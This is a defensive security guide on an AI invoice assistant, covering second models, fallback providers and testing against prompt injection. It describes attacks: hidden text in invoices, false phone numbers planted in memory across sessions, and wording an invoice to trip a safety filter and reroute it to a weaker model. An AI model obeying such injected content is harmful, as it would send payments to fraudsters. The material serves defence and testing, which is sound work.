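In June 2026, Microsoft announced a wider customer preview of a security scanner, code-named MDASH, that uses several models (Microsoft, 2026). More than 100 specialised agents look for flaws in software, check each suspected flaw and try to prove that an attacker could exploit it. The most capable models handle the hardest reasoning, and cheaper ones do the high-volume work. Microsoft says this approach lets it balance speed and cost against the number of flaws found, and makes the system less dependent on any one model.

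Microsoft also claims a score of 96.55 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, about 10 per cent higher than three weeks earlier. The announcement does not compare the system with the same agents running on a single model, so the score does not show how much the mix of models contributes. The favourable quotations in the announcement come from Microsoft's partners. Microsoft itself attributes the lasting advantage to the system around the models.

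Trying to prove that each flaw is real may matter more than the number of models used. If a test program breaks into the software, the flaw exists regardless of what any model predicted.

### When ordinary software is the better checker

A deterministic check is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. It can compare an account number with the supplier's record, add up the lines of an invoice, or look for an invoice number that the company has already paid. Such checks take a fraction of a second and cost almost nothing, and instructions written on the invoice cannot change the rules they apply.

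Checks against separate records also have errors that are largely independent of the model's. A comparison with the supplier's record fails if the record is wrong, but that has nothing to do with how a model reads a smudged digit. The errors are independent because a record such as a purchase order is a second source of information, which a second model reading the same page doesn't provide.

Simple arithmetic catches many misreadings. If a model reads €4,900 as €9,400, the total will usually not match the sum of the lines. European account numbers in the IBAN format contain two check digits, which reveal any single misread digit. A thief's account number also has valid check digits, so the company still has to compare the account number with the one on record.

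A second model is most useful for questions where no exact rule exists and a mistake would be expensive. For example, code can't determine whether "site lighting, phase 2" is part of the work that the company ordered, because the answer depends on what the words mean.

### Which steps of the invoice assistant need a second model

| Step | Main check | Second model? |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Supplier's record | No |
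| Amount, if there is a purchase order | Purchase order and the sum of the lines | No |
| Amount, if there is no purchase order | A separate reading of the page | Yes, and a disagreement goes to the clerk |
| Whether the work matches the order | Comparison of the two descriptions | Yes, as a judge |
| Answers about contract terms | Claim check against the cited passage | Only if the claim checker is itself a model |
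| Proposed memories | The write gate's fixed form | No |
| Summary of the morning's mail | The clerk can open the emails | No |
| Approval of a payment | The clerk | No |

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 invoices have no purchase order, such as those for urgent boiler repairs. For these, one model reads the extracted text, and a model from another family reads the image of the page. Neither is given the other's answer. If the amounts differ, the clerk sees both next to the part of the page that shows the amount. At the rates assumed earlier, with r at 0.5, she would see about six disagreements per 100 of these invoices, and one or two wrong amounts would pass the comparison. Invoices without a purchase order may also be harder to read than average, which would raise both numbers. She still has to approve every payment, so she may notice the remaining errors.

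A model judges whether the work matches the order. It gets the relevant line of the purchase order and the description on the invoice, and returns "yes", "no" or "unclear". A "no" or "unclear" puts the payment on hold. A "yes" only sends the payment to the clerk as usual, because the supplier wrote the description and may have worded it to influence the model.

Before paying for the second model, the company can run both on 1,000 past invoices for which it knows the correct amounts. Suppose the first model is wrong on 50, the second on 40, and both on 20. The correlation is then

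r = (0.020 − 0.050 × 0.040) / √(0.050 × 0.950 × 0.040 × 0.960) ≈ 0.42

The company should also count how often both models gave the same wrong amount, since the comparison would miss those invoices. If it finds 12, the true rate could be from about 0.6 to 2.1 per cent. The company may learn more from looking at the 12 invoices than from the rate. If most are faint scans, asking suppliers to send clearer ones would probably prevent more errors than adding a third model.

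## Keeping the feature working when a model fails, changes or is withdrawn

The invoice assistant already has a second model, which reads invoices without a purchase order. If the first model stops working, the second could take over its tasks. This is safe only if the company has tested the second model on those tasks, decided in advance when to switch, and limited what the second model may do. The company also needs a way to pay suppliers when no model is available.

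### Five ways to lose a model

**Outage.** On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error cut off some OpenAI users for about half an hour, several Claude models returned errors, and some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Smaller incidents are routine. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that a monitoring service counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October. The median length was just under two hours, and all but one were minor.

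A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. OpenAI did this in May 2026, when it changed GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*, 2026). OpenAI announced that change, but another provider might not.

**Retirement.** On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end developer access to GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. Under its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. But its list of shutdowns shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October to 14 January, so a team can't count on six. A model can also be withdrawn from one product and remain in another. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but stayed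 available to developers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

**Withdrawal on safety grounds.** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Its new, stricter filter blocks more harmless coding requests, so customers also had to deal with a change in behaviour.

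**Commercial decision.** On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cites a clause allowing cancellation after a change of ownership, and proposes 12 November as the end date. When that day came, OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it reversed the decision under a new agreement with SpaceX, by which time Cursor was called Grok Build. Customers who spent the autumn moving to another model turned out not to need the change, but they could not have known that in September.

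These cases call for different fallbacks:

| What goes wrong | Older model from the same provider | Same model through another cloud | Another provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | May fail too | May help | Helps, unless the outages share a cause |
| Change of behaviour | Helps if it has not changed | May change too | Helps |
| Retirement | Helps until its own retirement | May give more time | Helps |
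| Suspension of one model | Helps | Does not help | Helps |
| End of the contract | Does not help | Depends on the contract | Helps |

During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's other models kept working, but customers could not get Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft either. On 3 September, however, several of Anthropic's Opus models failed together.

### How much a second provider helps

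Suppose two services are each down 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down for

0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 13 minutes a year

Now suppose that 0.3 of each service's 0.5 per cent comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud host that both use. Both are then down for

0.003 × 8,760 hours ≈ 26 hours a year

Separate failures that happen to coincide add only about two minutes. The second service reduces the time without a model from 44 hours to 26 hours, but that is still far more than 13 minutes.

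The network company Cloudflare caused a shared outage on 18 November 2025. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot management system, and Cloudflare (2025) says no attack was involved. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours, or 0.06 per cent of a year. The example's 0.3 per cent, or 26 hours a year, would require about five such outages, so it is probably pessimistic for network failures alone.

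Nobody has established whether the outages of 3 September shared a cause. Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* points out that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, whose Memphis data centre failed that morning. This could explain the trouble at Claude and Grok, but not at ChatGPT. A customer who had chosen Claude and Grok as independent services might not have known about the link. Cursor had several suppliers but still had problems that day, which it blamed on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

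The calculation also leaves out the time needed to switch. If the first service's 44 hours of downtime consist of 22 two-hour outages, and software takes five minutes to detect each outage and switch, the feature loses 110 minutes a year to switching. Reducing that loss requires faster switching, which also makes false switches more likely.

### Preparing the switch

1. **Pin the version.** Providers often offer a model under a general name, such as gpt-5, and a dated one, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The general name may later point to a newer version, so the feature should use the dated one and log it with each answer. Pinning does not prevent retirement, and in OpenAI's list both names for GPT-5 stop working on the same day. Software can read a model's shutdown date from OpenAI's model list and warn the team.

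2. **Keep prompts and tool definitions portable.** They belong in the company's own code, with a small adapter that translates them into each provider's format. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts, its Agent Builder and its evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026. A team that kept both its prompts and its tests there had to move them before it could test anything else. Even models from one provider differ. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), GPT-5 accepts a "minimal" reasoning setting that its replacements lack, and one replacement can call tools only through a newer interface.

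3. **Qualify the fallback before it is needed.** OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost. A feature that reads untrusted content also needs to pass the same attack tests as before, with its abstention threshold retuned. The result soon goes out of date. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 was GPT-5.5 in June, according to the developer forum thread *Clarification needed*, then GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December GPT-6.2 Sol. The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes the prompts, the tools or either model.

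4. **Define what triggers the switch.** The company should measure failures itself. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* cautions that its published availability is an average over all customers and models, so one customer's may differ. User reports are unverified and may reflect someone's own connection. A reasonable trigger is that most requests fail for ten minutes and a fixed test request fails as well. For a change of behaviour, the trigger is a failed daily test, and for a retirement it is a date in the calendar.

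5. **Reduce permissions while on the fallback.** The fallback has less of a record in real use, and staff know less about its mistakes. It should start with the tools that do least harm and get others back only if the outage lasts.

6. **Offer a mode with no model.** The ordinary software that checks payments should work from a form that a person fills in. Staff should practise this a few times a year.

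For the invoice assistant, steps 5 and 6 could look like this:

| Task | Normal operation | On the fallback | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice with a purchase order | First model | Second model | Clerk types in the amount |
| Read an invoice without one | Both models, compared | Clerk types in the amount | Clerk types in the amount |
| Judge whether the work matches the order | Second model, then the clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
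| Email a supplier | Assistant | Assistant drafts, clerk sends | Clerk |
| Write to memory | Through the write gate | Off | Off |
| Supply the account number | Supplier's record | Supplier's record | Supplier's record |
| Approve the payment | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |

Once the second model replaces the first, no other model is left to check it. The assistant can still read invoices that have no purchase order, but it can no longer compare two models' readings of them.

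When no model is available, the clerk uses a form to choose the supplier from the company's list and enter the amount and invoice number. The payment system still looks up the account, compares the amount with the purchase order and rejects duplicates. At three minutes each, forty invoices take two hours. Without the form, she might pay through the bank's website, where none of these checks apply.

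Improvised workarounds can also outlast the outage. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, such as who approved emergency changes to network routing, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone had opened supplier accounts "just for now". A colleague who pastes supplier contracts into a free chatbot during an outage is improvising a similar workaround.

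A fallback may restore only some of a feature's functions, so a team should test each one on it, including scheduled jobs that nobody watches. When OpenAI proposed to leave Cursor, users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would have restored chat and agent requests but not autocomplete, background agents or automations. TecAdmin notes that requests for a retired OpenAI model get an error and are not passed to its replacement, so a nightly job can stop without any user noticing.

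### What an attacker gains from a second model

The second provider receives the company's data, which means another contract, another set of retention rules, and another place where the data can leak. The company also has to protect another set of credentials. A key for a standby service may go unused for months, so a thief could use it for a long time unnoticed. Software should raise an alarm whenever someone uses the key while the fallback is off.

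An attacker may also be able to force the switch. Suppose an injection succeeds 2 per cent of the time against the first model and 10 per cent against the fallback, which runs for 1 per cent of the year. An attacker who sends it at a random time succeeds with a probability of

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 2.1%

Against an attacker who can cause the switch to the fallback, the feature is only as secure as its weaker model. That attacker gets the full 10 per cent, even though the fallback seems to make almost no difference.

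The simplest way to force a switch is to exploit a rule that retries failed requests on the other model. A fraudster sends an invoice that makes the first model time out or refuse, and the software passes it to the weaker one. Some providers' safety filters also cause a switch. When Anthropic's filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A fraudster could conceivably add a paragraph about software vulnerabilities to an invoice to get Opus 4.8 to read it. Opus 4.8 may resist injections just as well, but a company that has tested only Fable 5 would not know.

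Three rules make a forced switch harder:

- If one document fails, software holds it for the clerk and does not try it on another model.
- The fixed test request contains no outside text, so nobody can make it fail by sending a strange invoice.
- Each sender has a limit on messages and pages, so that a flood of mail cannot use up the company's quota with the provider and cause an outage that way.

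The log should also show which model handled each document. If a supplier's invoices always seem to arrive during a switch, someone should investigate.

### Running a model on the company's own servers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone may run a copy. A company that keeps a copy decides when to change it. The copy keeps working if the model's developer goes out of business or ends a contract with someone else. An outage at a commercial provider does not affect the copy unless the company's servers depend on the same network or cloud host.

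In return, the company takes over the provider's security work. It has to download the weights from a trustworthy source and check their hash, install updates to the software that runs the model, and restrict who can reach the server or replace the files. It also has to add its own filters and watch for misuse. A fallback server that handles the invoices but that nobody has updated for a year may be easier to break into than the rest of the system.

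The company also pays for hardware that sits idle most of the time. If it switches the hardware off to save money, it has to test regularly that the model still starts. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but they may do worse on both the ordinary tests and the attacks. A self-hosted model therefore makes sense for a company that already runs its own servers well or whose data must stay on its premises. For most others, a second commercial provider is less work.

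### When one model is the better choice

A team with limited time may get more security from one well-tested model and a good manual procedure than from two partly tested models. This is usually true if the work can wait a day or if no available fallback passes the attack tests. Using one model is also a good choice if the likely fallback depends on the same host, since the company would take on the full security burden of a second model for little extra availability.

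A team that uses only one model should still pin its version, keep its prompts portable and test a possible replacement once or twice a year. It does not need to send the replacement any real data or keep a live key for it. These steps would not help in a two-hour outage, but they could save weeks of work after a retirement notice or a suspension like Fable 5's.

A feature that answers urgent calls at night needs a fallback that starts automatically, because there may be nobody to take over. The team has to either accept the risk of a forced switch or design the fallback to do very little, such as taking a message and paging a person.

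The invoice assistant is somewhere in between. Suppliers usually allow 14 or 30 days for payment, so a two-hour outage delays nothing important, and the clerk can enter the few invoices due that day by hand. If an outage lasts longer than a working day, the company can switch to the second model, which it already pays for. The head of accounts should decide whether to switch, because an automatic switch would save only a few hours and a fraudster could trigger it deliberately.

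## Testing the controls and showing a reviewer that they work

The head of accounts should switch the invoice assistant to its second model only after someone has tested that model on real invoices and on attacks. The other controls need tests too, separately and together, because one control can weaken another or hide its faults. An auditor, an insurer or a large customer may also ask for proof that the controls work, and the same tests can provide it if the company records exactly what it tested and what got through.

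### Six groups of tests

The team runs the tests on a copy of the whole assistant. The copy uses fictional suppliers, its own memory store and a payment system that records payments without sending money.

| Group | Examples | The assistant passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Past invoices with known correct results | Payee and amount are right |
| Accidental errors | A faint scan, two suppliers with similar names, a missing reference | It gets the detail right or holds the invoice |
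| Injected instructions | An email that tells it to send another supplier's prices | It makes no tool call that the attacker wanted |
| Plain false content | A forged invoice, an overpriced one, a planted guide to payments | No wrong payment goes through, and answers show their source |
| Attacks over several sessions | A false phone number in one session, a new bank account in a later one | Nobody confirms the account on the false number |
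| Media attacks | A picture that changes when shrunk, a PDF whose text differs from its page | The clerk and the model see the same content, or the file is on hold |

Ordinary code should check the results by inspecting the copy afterwards, as in AgentDojo. Each attack also needs a harmless version, such as the same PDF without the hidden text. If the assistant holds both files, it has probably reacted to something other than the attack.

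For attacks over several sessions, the copy has to keep its memory between sessions but return to a clean state between trials, so that a note planted in one trial cannot affect the next. The team should send the same false note through every route into memory. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* lists a common fault in which software checks what users submit but not tool outputs, messages between agents or summaries an agent writes for itself.

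The clerk is also a control, so she needs to be tested. Over two months, the team could slip 40 wrong proposals into her normal queue, marked so that the payment system will never send them, and count how many she rejects. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, supports this kind of testing. It requires a company that relies on human oversight to control a risk to verify the technical measures that make the oversight work.

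### Each control alone, all together, and one removed

Suppose 300 invoices carry hidden text meant to get a thief's account number into a payment proposal. Three controls stand in the way: an injection detector, the page cleaning that removes hidden text, and the lookup that takes account numbers only from the supplier's record. The results might be:

| Controls switched on | Wrong accounts in proposals, out of 300 |
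|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Detector only | 48 |
| Page cleaning only | 66 |
| Account lookup only | 0 |
| All three | 0 |
| All except the detector | 0 |
| All except page cleaning | 0 |
| All except account lookup | 42 |

The last row shows that blocking every test attack depends on the lookup. Without it, the other two controls together let 42 attacks through, so staff need an alarm in case a faulty update disables the lookup. If the team tested only the complete system, it would see that no attacks got through and might credit all three controls.

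The detector and the page cleaning also mostly stop the same attacks. Used alone, the detector lets through 40 per cent of the 120 successful attacks, and page cleaning lets through 55 per cent. Together they let through 42 attacks, compared with about 26 if they worked independently (120 × 0.40 × 0.55).

Removing the detector doesn't change the result of this test, but the test counts only wrong account numbers. The team should check what else the detector catches before removing it.

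One way to test a set of controls is to run the system with none of them, all of them, each one alone and each one removed. With three controls, this takes eight runs and covers every combination. With seven controls, it takes only 16 runs, while covering every combination would take 128.

Running everything together also shows the combined burden on honest work. If five checks each wrongly hold 1 per cent of good invoices, and do so independently, together they hold

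1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

A team that tested the five controls separately might approve each one and still be surprised by their combined effect on the clerk's queue. The order of the controls also matters, because the detector has to read each file before page cleaning runs.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker cause the harm? | Attack success rate |
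| Where do attacks stop? | Success rate at each stage: stored, recalled, used, proposed, paid |
| How much honest work does a control disturb? | False positive rate, and the clerk's extra minutes a week |
| Does the assistant do its job on an ordinary day? | Utility without an attack |
| Can an attacker disrupt it without stealing anything? | Utility under attack |
| How long does the damage last? | Time to detect, contain and repair |

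An attack success rate means little until the team has stated the attacker's goal. In the example above, an attack succeeds when a wrong account number gets into a proposal. If an attack succeeded only when money left the company, the clerk's rejections would lower the rate without any change to the software.

To measure repair, someone plants a false phone number in the copy, lets the assistant use it for a simulated month, and then tells staff only that a supplier has not received its money. The team measures how long staff take to stop further payments, find the original email and restore the memory, and counts how many good notes they lose. The team measures detection time separately, because in the Keller Bau fraud 30 days passed between the false email and the supplier's complaint, and halving a two-day repair would have made little difference.

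### What a test without failures shows

Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail. The true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate 300 attempts would all fail about once in 20 tests. In general, after n failed attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate p is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes m independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63 per cent.

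| Failed attacks in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

These are upper bounds, and the true rates may be much lower. But to be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the team needs about 2,800 trials without a successful attack. The team can run that many trials with automated email tests, but not with exercises that involve a clerk.

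The trials also have to be independent. If the team writes 30 attacks and runs each ten times, the ten runs of one attack will tend to succeed or fail together. The formula for the effective number of judges on a panel gives a rough correction. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same attack, 300 runs are worth

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5. Repeated runs are still useful, since a model may resist an attack nine times and follow it on the tenth. But new attacks add more information than further repeats.

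One successful attack in 300 raises the upper bound on the success rate to about 1.6 per cent. The team should then fix the flaw and test the system on new attacks, because zero successes in a rerun of the same 300 would mostly show that the fix works on the attack it was written for.

Some controls need far fewer trials. The payment tool has no field for an account number, so no wording of an email can supply one. The useful test is to check whether every route into the payment system, including the manual form and any scheduled jobs, goes through the lookup.

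Chance affects utility figures too. If the assistant handles 95 per cent of 300 past invoices correctly, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of two points after an update could be luck. The team will learn more by running both versions on the same invoices and reading the ones where the results differ.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

All these bounds assume that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. But a fraudster can look for a kind of attack that the test leaves out, as Nasr and colleagues did when they got past twelve published defences.

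A fixed list of test attacks also becomes easier to pass over time. Developers adjust prompts and filters until the known attacks fail, and a model's provider may have trained it on published attacks. The test score then improves more than the system's resistance to new attacks.

The team can reduce this problem by withholding some attacks from the developers until the final test. It should also hire testers who did not build the assistant, as ETSI recommends, and give them the system prompt, the detector's rules and a fixed number of hours. The testers should report what they knew and how many attempts they made. If two testers with full knowledge fail to get past the controls in 40 hours, that is better evidence than a test in which 300 old attacks all fail, though its strength depends on the testers' skill.

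Testers can find new attack ideas in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. The project has also produced playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. A new release of ATLAS now comes out each month, so the test record should name the one used.

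### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version tested. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they plan to use, and recommends treating a major update as a new version with its own security tests. A draft requirement from HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, calls for an assessment before a new model goes live, before a significant infrastructure change, and at least once a year.

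HITRUST's triggers do not include a changed prompt or a new data source, and either can open a new route for an attacker. A fuller list for the invoice assistant would be:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version, including the fallback | All six groups, after resetting thresholds |
| New system prompt | Ordinary tasks, abstention and injected instructions |
| New tool or wider permission | Every route from untrusted content to that tool, then injections and attacks over several sessions |
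| New data source or connector | False content, planted documents and reading permissions |
| New image or PDF software | Media attacks and small print |
| New field in the memory form | Attacks over several sessions and a repair exercise |
| None for a year | All six groups, with new attacks |

The daily test for unannounced model changes can include 50 attacks and raise an alarm if any of them succeeds. If the attack success rate has risen from 0.1 to 5 per cent, there is a 92 per cent chance of an alarm that day. If the rate is still 0.1 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is about 5 per cent a day, or roughly one every three weeks.

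### What reviewers ask for

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the most detailed checklist. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each written so that a tester can verify it. There are three levels:

- **Level 1** is a baseline for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools.
- **Level 2** is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. OWASP says most systems in production should reach at least this level.
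- **Level 3** is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

The invoice assistant should aim for Level 2, and perhaps for Level 3 in the parts that handle payments if the sums are large.

Identifiers can change between versions, so OWASP advises including the version number. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A team that prepared its evidence from a draft should check every identifier against the released text. Beard writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary for security managers, that the chapter on agents also covers human approval of high-impact actions, limits on loops and a way to shut an agent down.

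ETSI's standard is shorter and more general. It has 13 principles and distinguishes what companies "shall" do from what they "should" do. The company counts as both developer and system operator, because it built the assistant and runs it. Much of the same evidence fits both documents:

| Evidence | AISVS 1.0 chapter | ETSI provision |
|---|---|---|
| Media tests | 2, input validation | 5.2.1-4.1, checking and cleaning inputs |
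| Model changes and retests | 3, model lifecycle | 5.2.3-3 and 5.4.1-2, repeated evaluation |
| Claim checks | 7, model behaviour and output control | 5.1.4-2, outputs that people can assess |
| Write gate and repair exercise | 8, memory and vector databases | 5.2.1-3.1, restoring a known good state |
| Tool permissions | 9, agents | 5.1.2-6, only the permissions needed |
| Tests by informed attackers | 11, adversarial robustness | 5.2.5-2.1, independent testers |
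| Logs | 12, monitoring | 5.4.2-1, logging system and user actions |

This matches whole chapters, so the company still has to choose the individual requirements in each. ETSI also requires the company to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans, so an unrehearsed plan would not be enough.

A reviewer who works from ATLAS will start from attacks and ask which mitigations the company uses. The ATLAS mitigation called Memory Hardening roughly matches the write gate and separate memory stores, and the one called Use Ensemble Methods roughly matches the second model. For an ensemble, the company should also report how often the models in it make the same mistake.

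AWS describes five levels of maturity for agent memory:

| Level | What AWS expects |
|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Shared memory, no checks on writes |
| 2, Emerging | Memory divided by user or session, checks of type and length, central logs |
| 3, Defined | Automatic partitions, several layers of checks, grounding checks on high-stakes outputs |
| 4, Proactive | Integrity codes on every read, the same checks on every write path, alarms for unusual access |
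| 5, Optimized | Routine exercises that simulate poisoning, and automatic containment |

The invoice assistant's gate covers every write path, which is a feature of level 4, but the assistant would not fully meet that level without integrity codes. A team should not use the levels to decide what to do first. Routine poisoning exercises appear only at level 5, yet AWS recommends them in its advice on isolating memory. A simple exercise costs little and may show that the company should fix its write path before it spends anything on integrity codes.

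NIST, the US standards institute, has less to offer so far. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Until 20 October 2026 the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), and reviewers may still use that name. NIST plans guidance for five uses, including assistants built on language models, single agents and groups of agents. It hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline, but only for predictive AI. By early December the project page listed no public draft of any overlay, so a supplier that claims to comply with the overlays for agents is claiming too much.

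### Accuracy and cybersecurity under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of systems that it classes as high-risk. The text in European Commission's *Article 15* requires that such a system:

- reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keeps it throughout its life
- states its accuracy, and the measures used, in its instructions for use
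- is as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one option
- limits feedback loops if it continues to learn in use, so that biased outputs do not distort its later inputs
- resists outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance.

Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned model components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The last category probably covers prompt injection, though Article 15 does not name it.

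The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus that amended the Act, in force since 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
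| Systems built into products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

An assistant that prepares payments to suppliers is probably not high-risk, because it belongs to neither group. The expenses feature may be, because employment is a listed field and a detector that marks employees' receipts as suspicious could affect how the company treats those employees. A lawyer should decide whether the feature is high-risk before the company uses it.

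Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum attack success rate. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. For now, a provider has to choose its own measures and justify them.

### Measured effect and expert judgement

Most of this guidance rests on expert judgement. A tester can confirm that an agent's credentials rotate on schedule, as AISVS requires, but the test does not measure how many attacks the rotation prevents. ETSI supports its principles with references to other guidance and gives no pass marks. The AWS levels describe features, and AWS does not report that companies at level 4 have fewer poisoned memories than companies at level 2. The case studies in ATLAS are evidence that attacks happen, but they do not measure how well mitigations work.

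The pattern is clear in tables of controls from RAND, a US research organisation, which list each control with the threats it addresses and a sentence on why it is relevant. For instance, RAND advises developers to specify output formats, ask for citations and validate the result with deterministic code, because this helps to prevent injection and unsafe handling of data. The reasoning is sound, but the tables give no figure for how much the control helps or what it costs.

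Judgement is enough to assess controls that open or close a route. For example, no trial is needed to show that an assistant cannot call a record-editing tool it does not have. Judgement is less reliable for detectors, memory filters and second models, which stop some attacks, miss others and interfere with legitimate work. Published measurements exist for several of these, including Bhowmik's on the drawbacks of memory defences, but they come from particular models and datasets.

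A company can use the standards to find controls it has forgotten, and its own tests to measure how well the controls work. If a reviewer asks for a control that has no measurable effect in those tests, the company can show the results and explain what it does instead, though some reviewers will still insist on the control.

### One page of evidence

The company can summarise its tests on a single page, headed with the date and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. The results here are invented:

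| Control | Test | Result | Known gap | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number from the record | 300 attacks, other controls off | 0 wrong accounts; true rate may be up to 1% | A record that is itself wrong | Head of accounts |
| Phone check before a change of account | 20 staged letters | 19 handled correctly; one clerk called the number in the letter | New form not yet retested | Head of accounts |
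| Detector and page cleaning | Same 300 attacks, lookup off | 42 wrong accounts | Both miss the same attacks | Security lead |
| Write gate | 300 false notes by every write path | 6 stored, none with bank details | Plausible values in permitted fields | Lead developer |
| Claim checker | 1,000 labelled claims | Caught 24 of 30 errors; 49 false alarms | Few errors in the sample | Lead developer |
| Second reading of amounts | 1,000 past invoices | Same wrong amount from both models on 12 | Faint scans | Lead developer |
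| Clerk's approval | 40 wrong proposals over two months | Rejected 31 | Most misses came late in the day | Head of accounts |
| Memory repair | One exercise | Payments stopped in 1 hour, memory restored in 2 days | Numbers copied to personal phones | Security lead |
| Work without a model | Half a day, 40 invoices | Finished in 2 hours 10 minutes | Only one clerk has practised | Head of accounts |

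The company keeps the test files, logs and AISVS or ETSI references for each row, so a reviewer can pick a row and ask to see its test run again.

The owner of each row decides whether to fix its gap or accept it, and records the reason and the next review date. The phone check should come first, because one clerk in the 20 staged cases called the number in the letter, and because a wrong number in the supplier's record would also defeat the account lookup in the row above.
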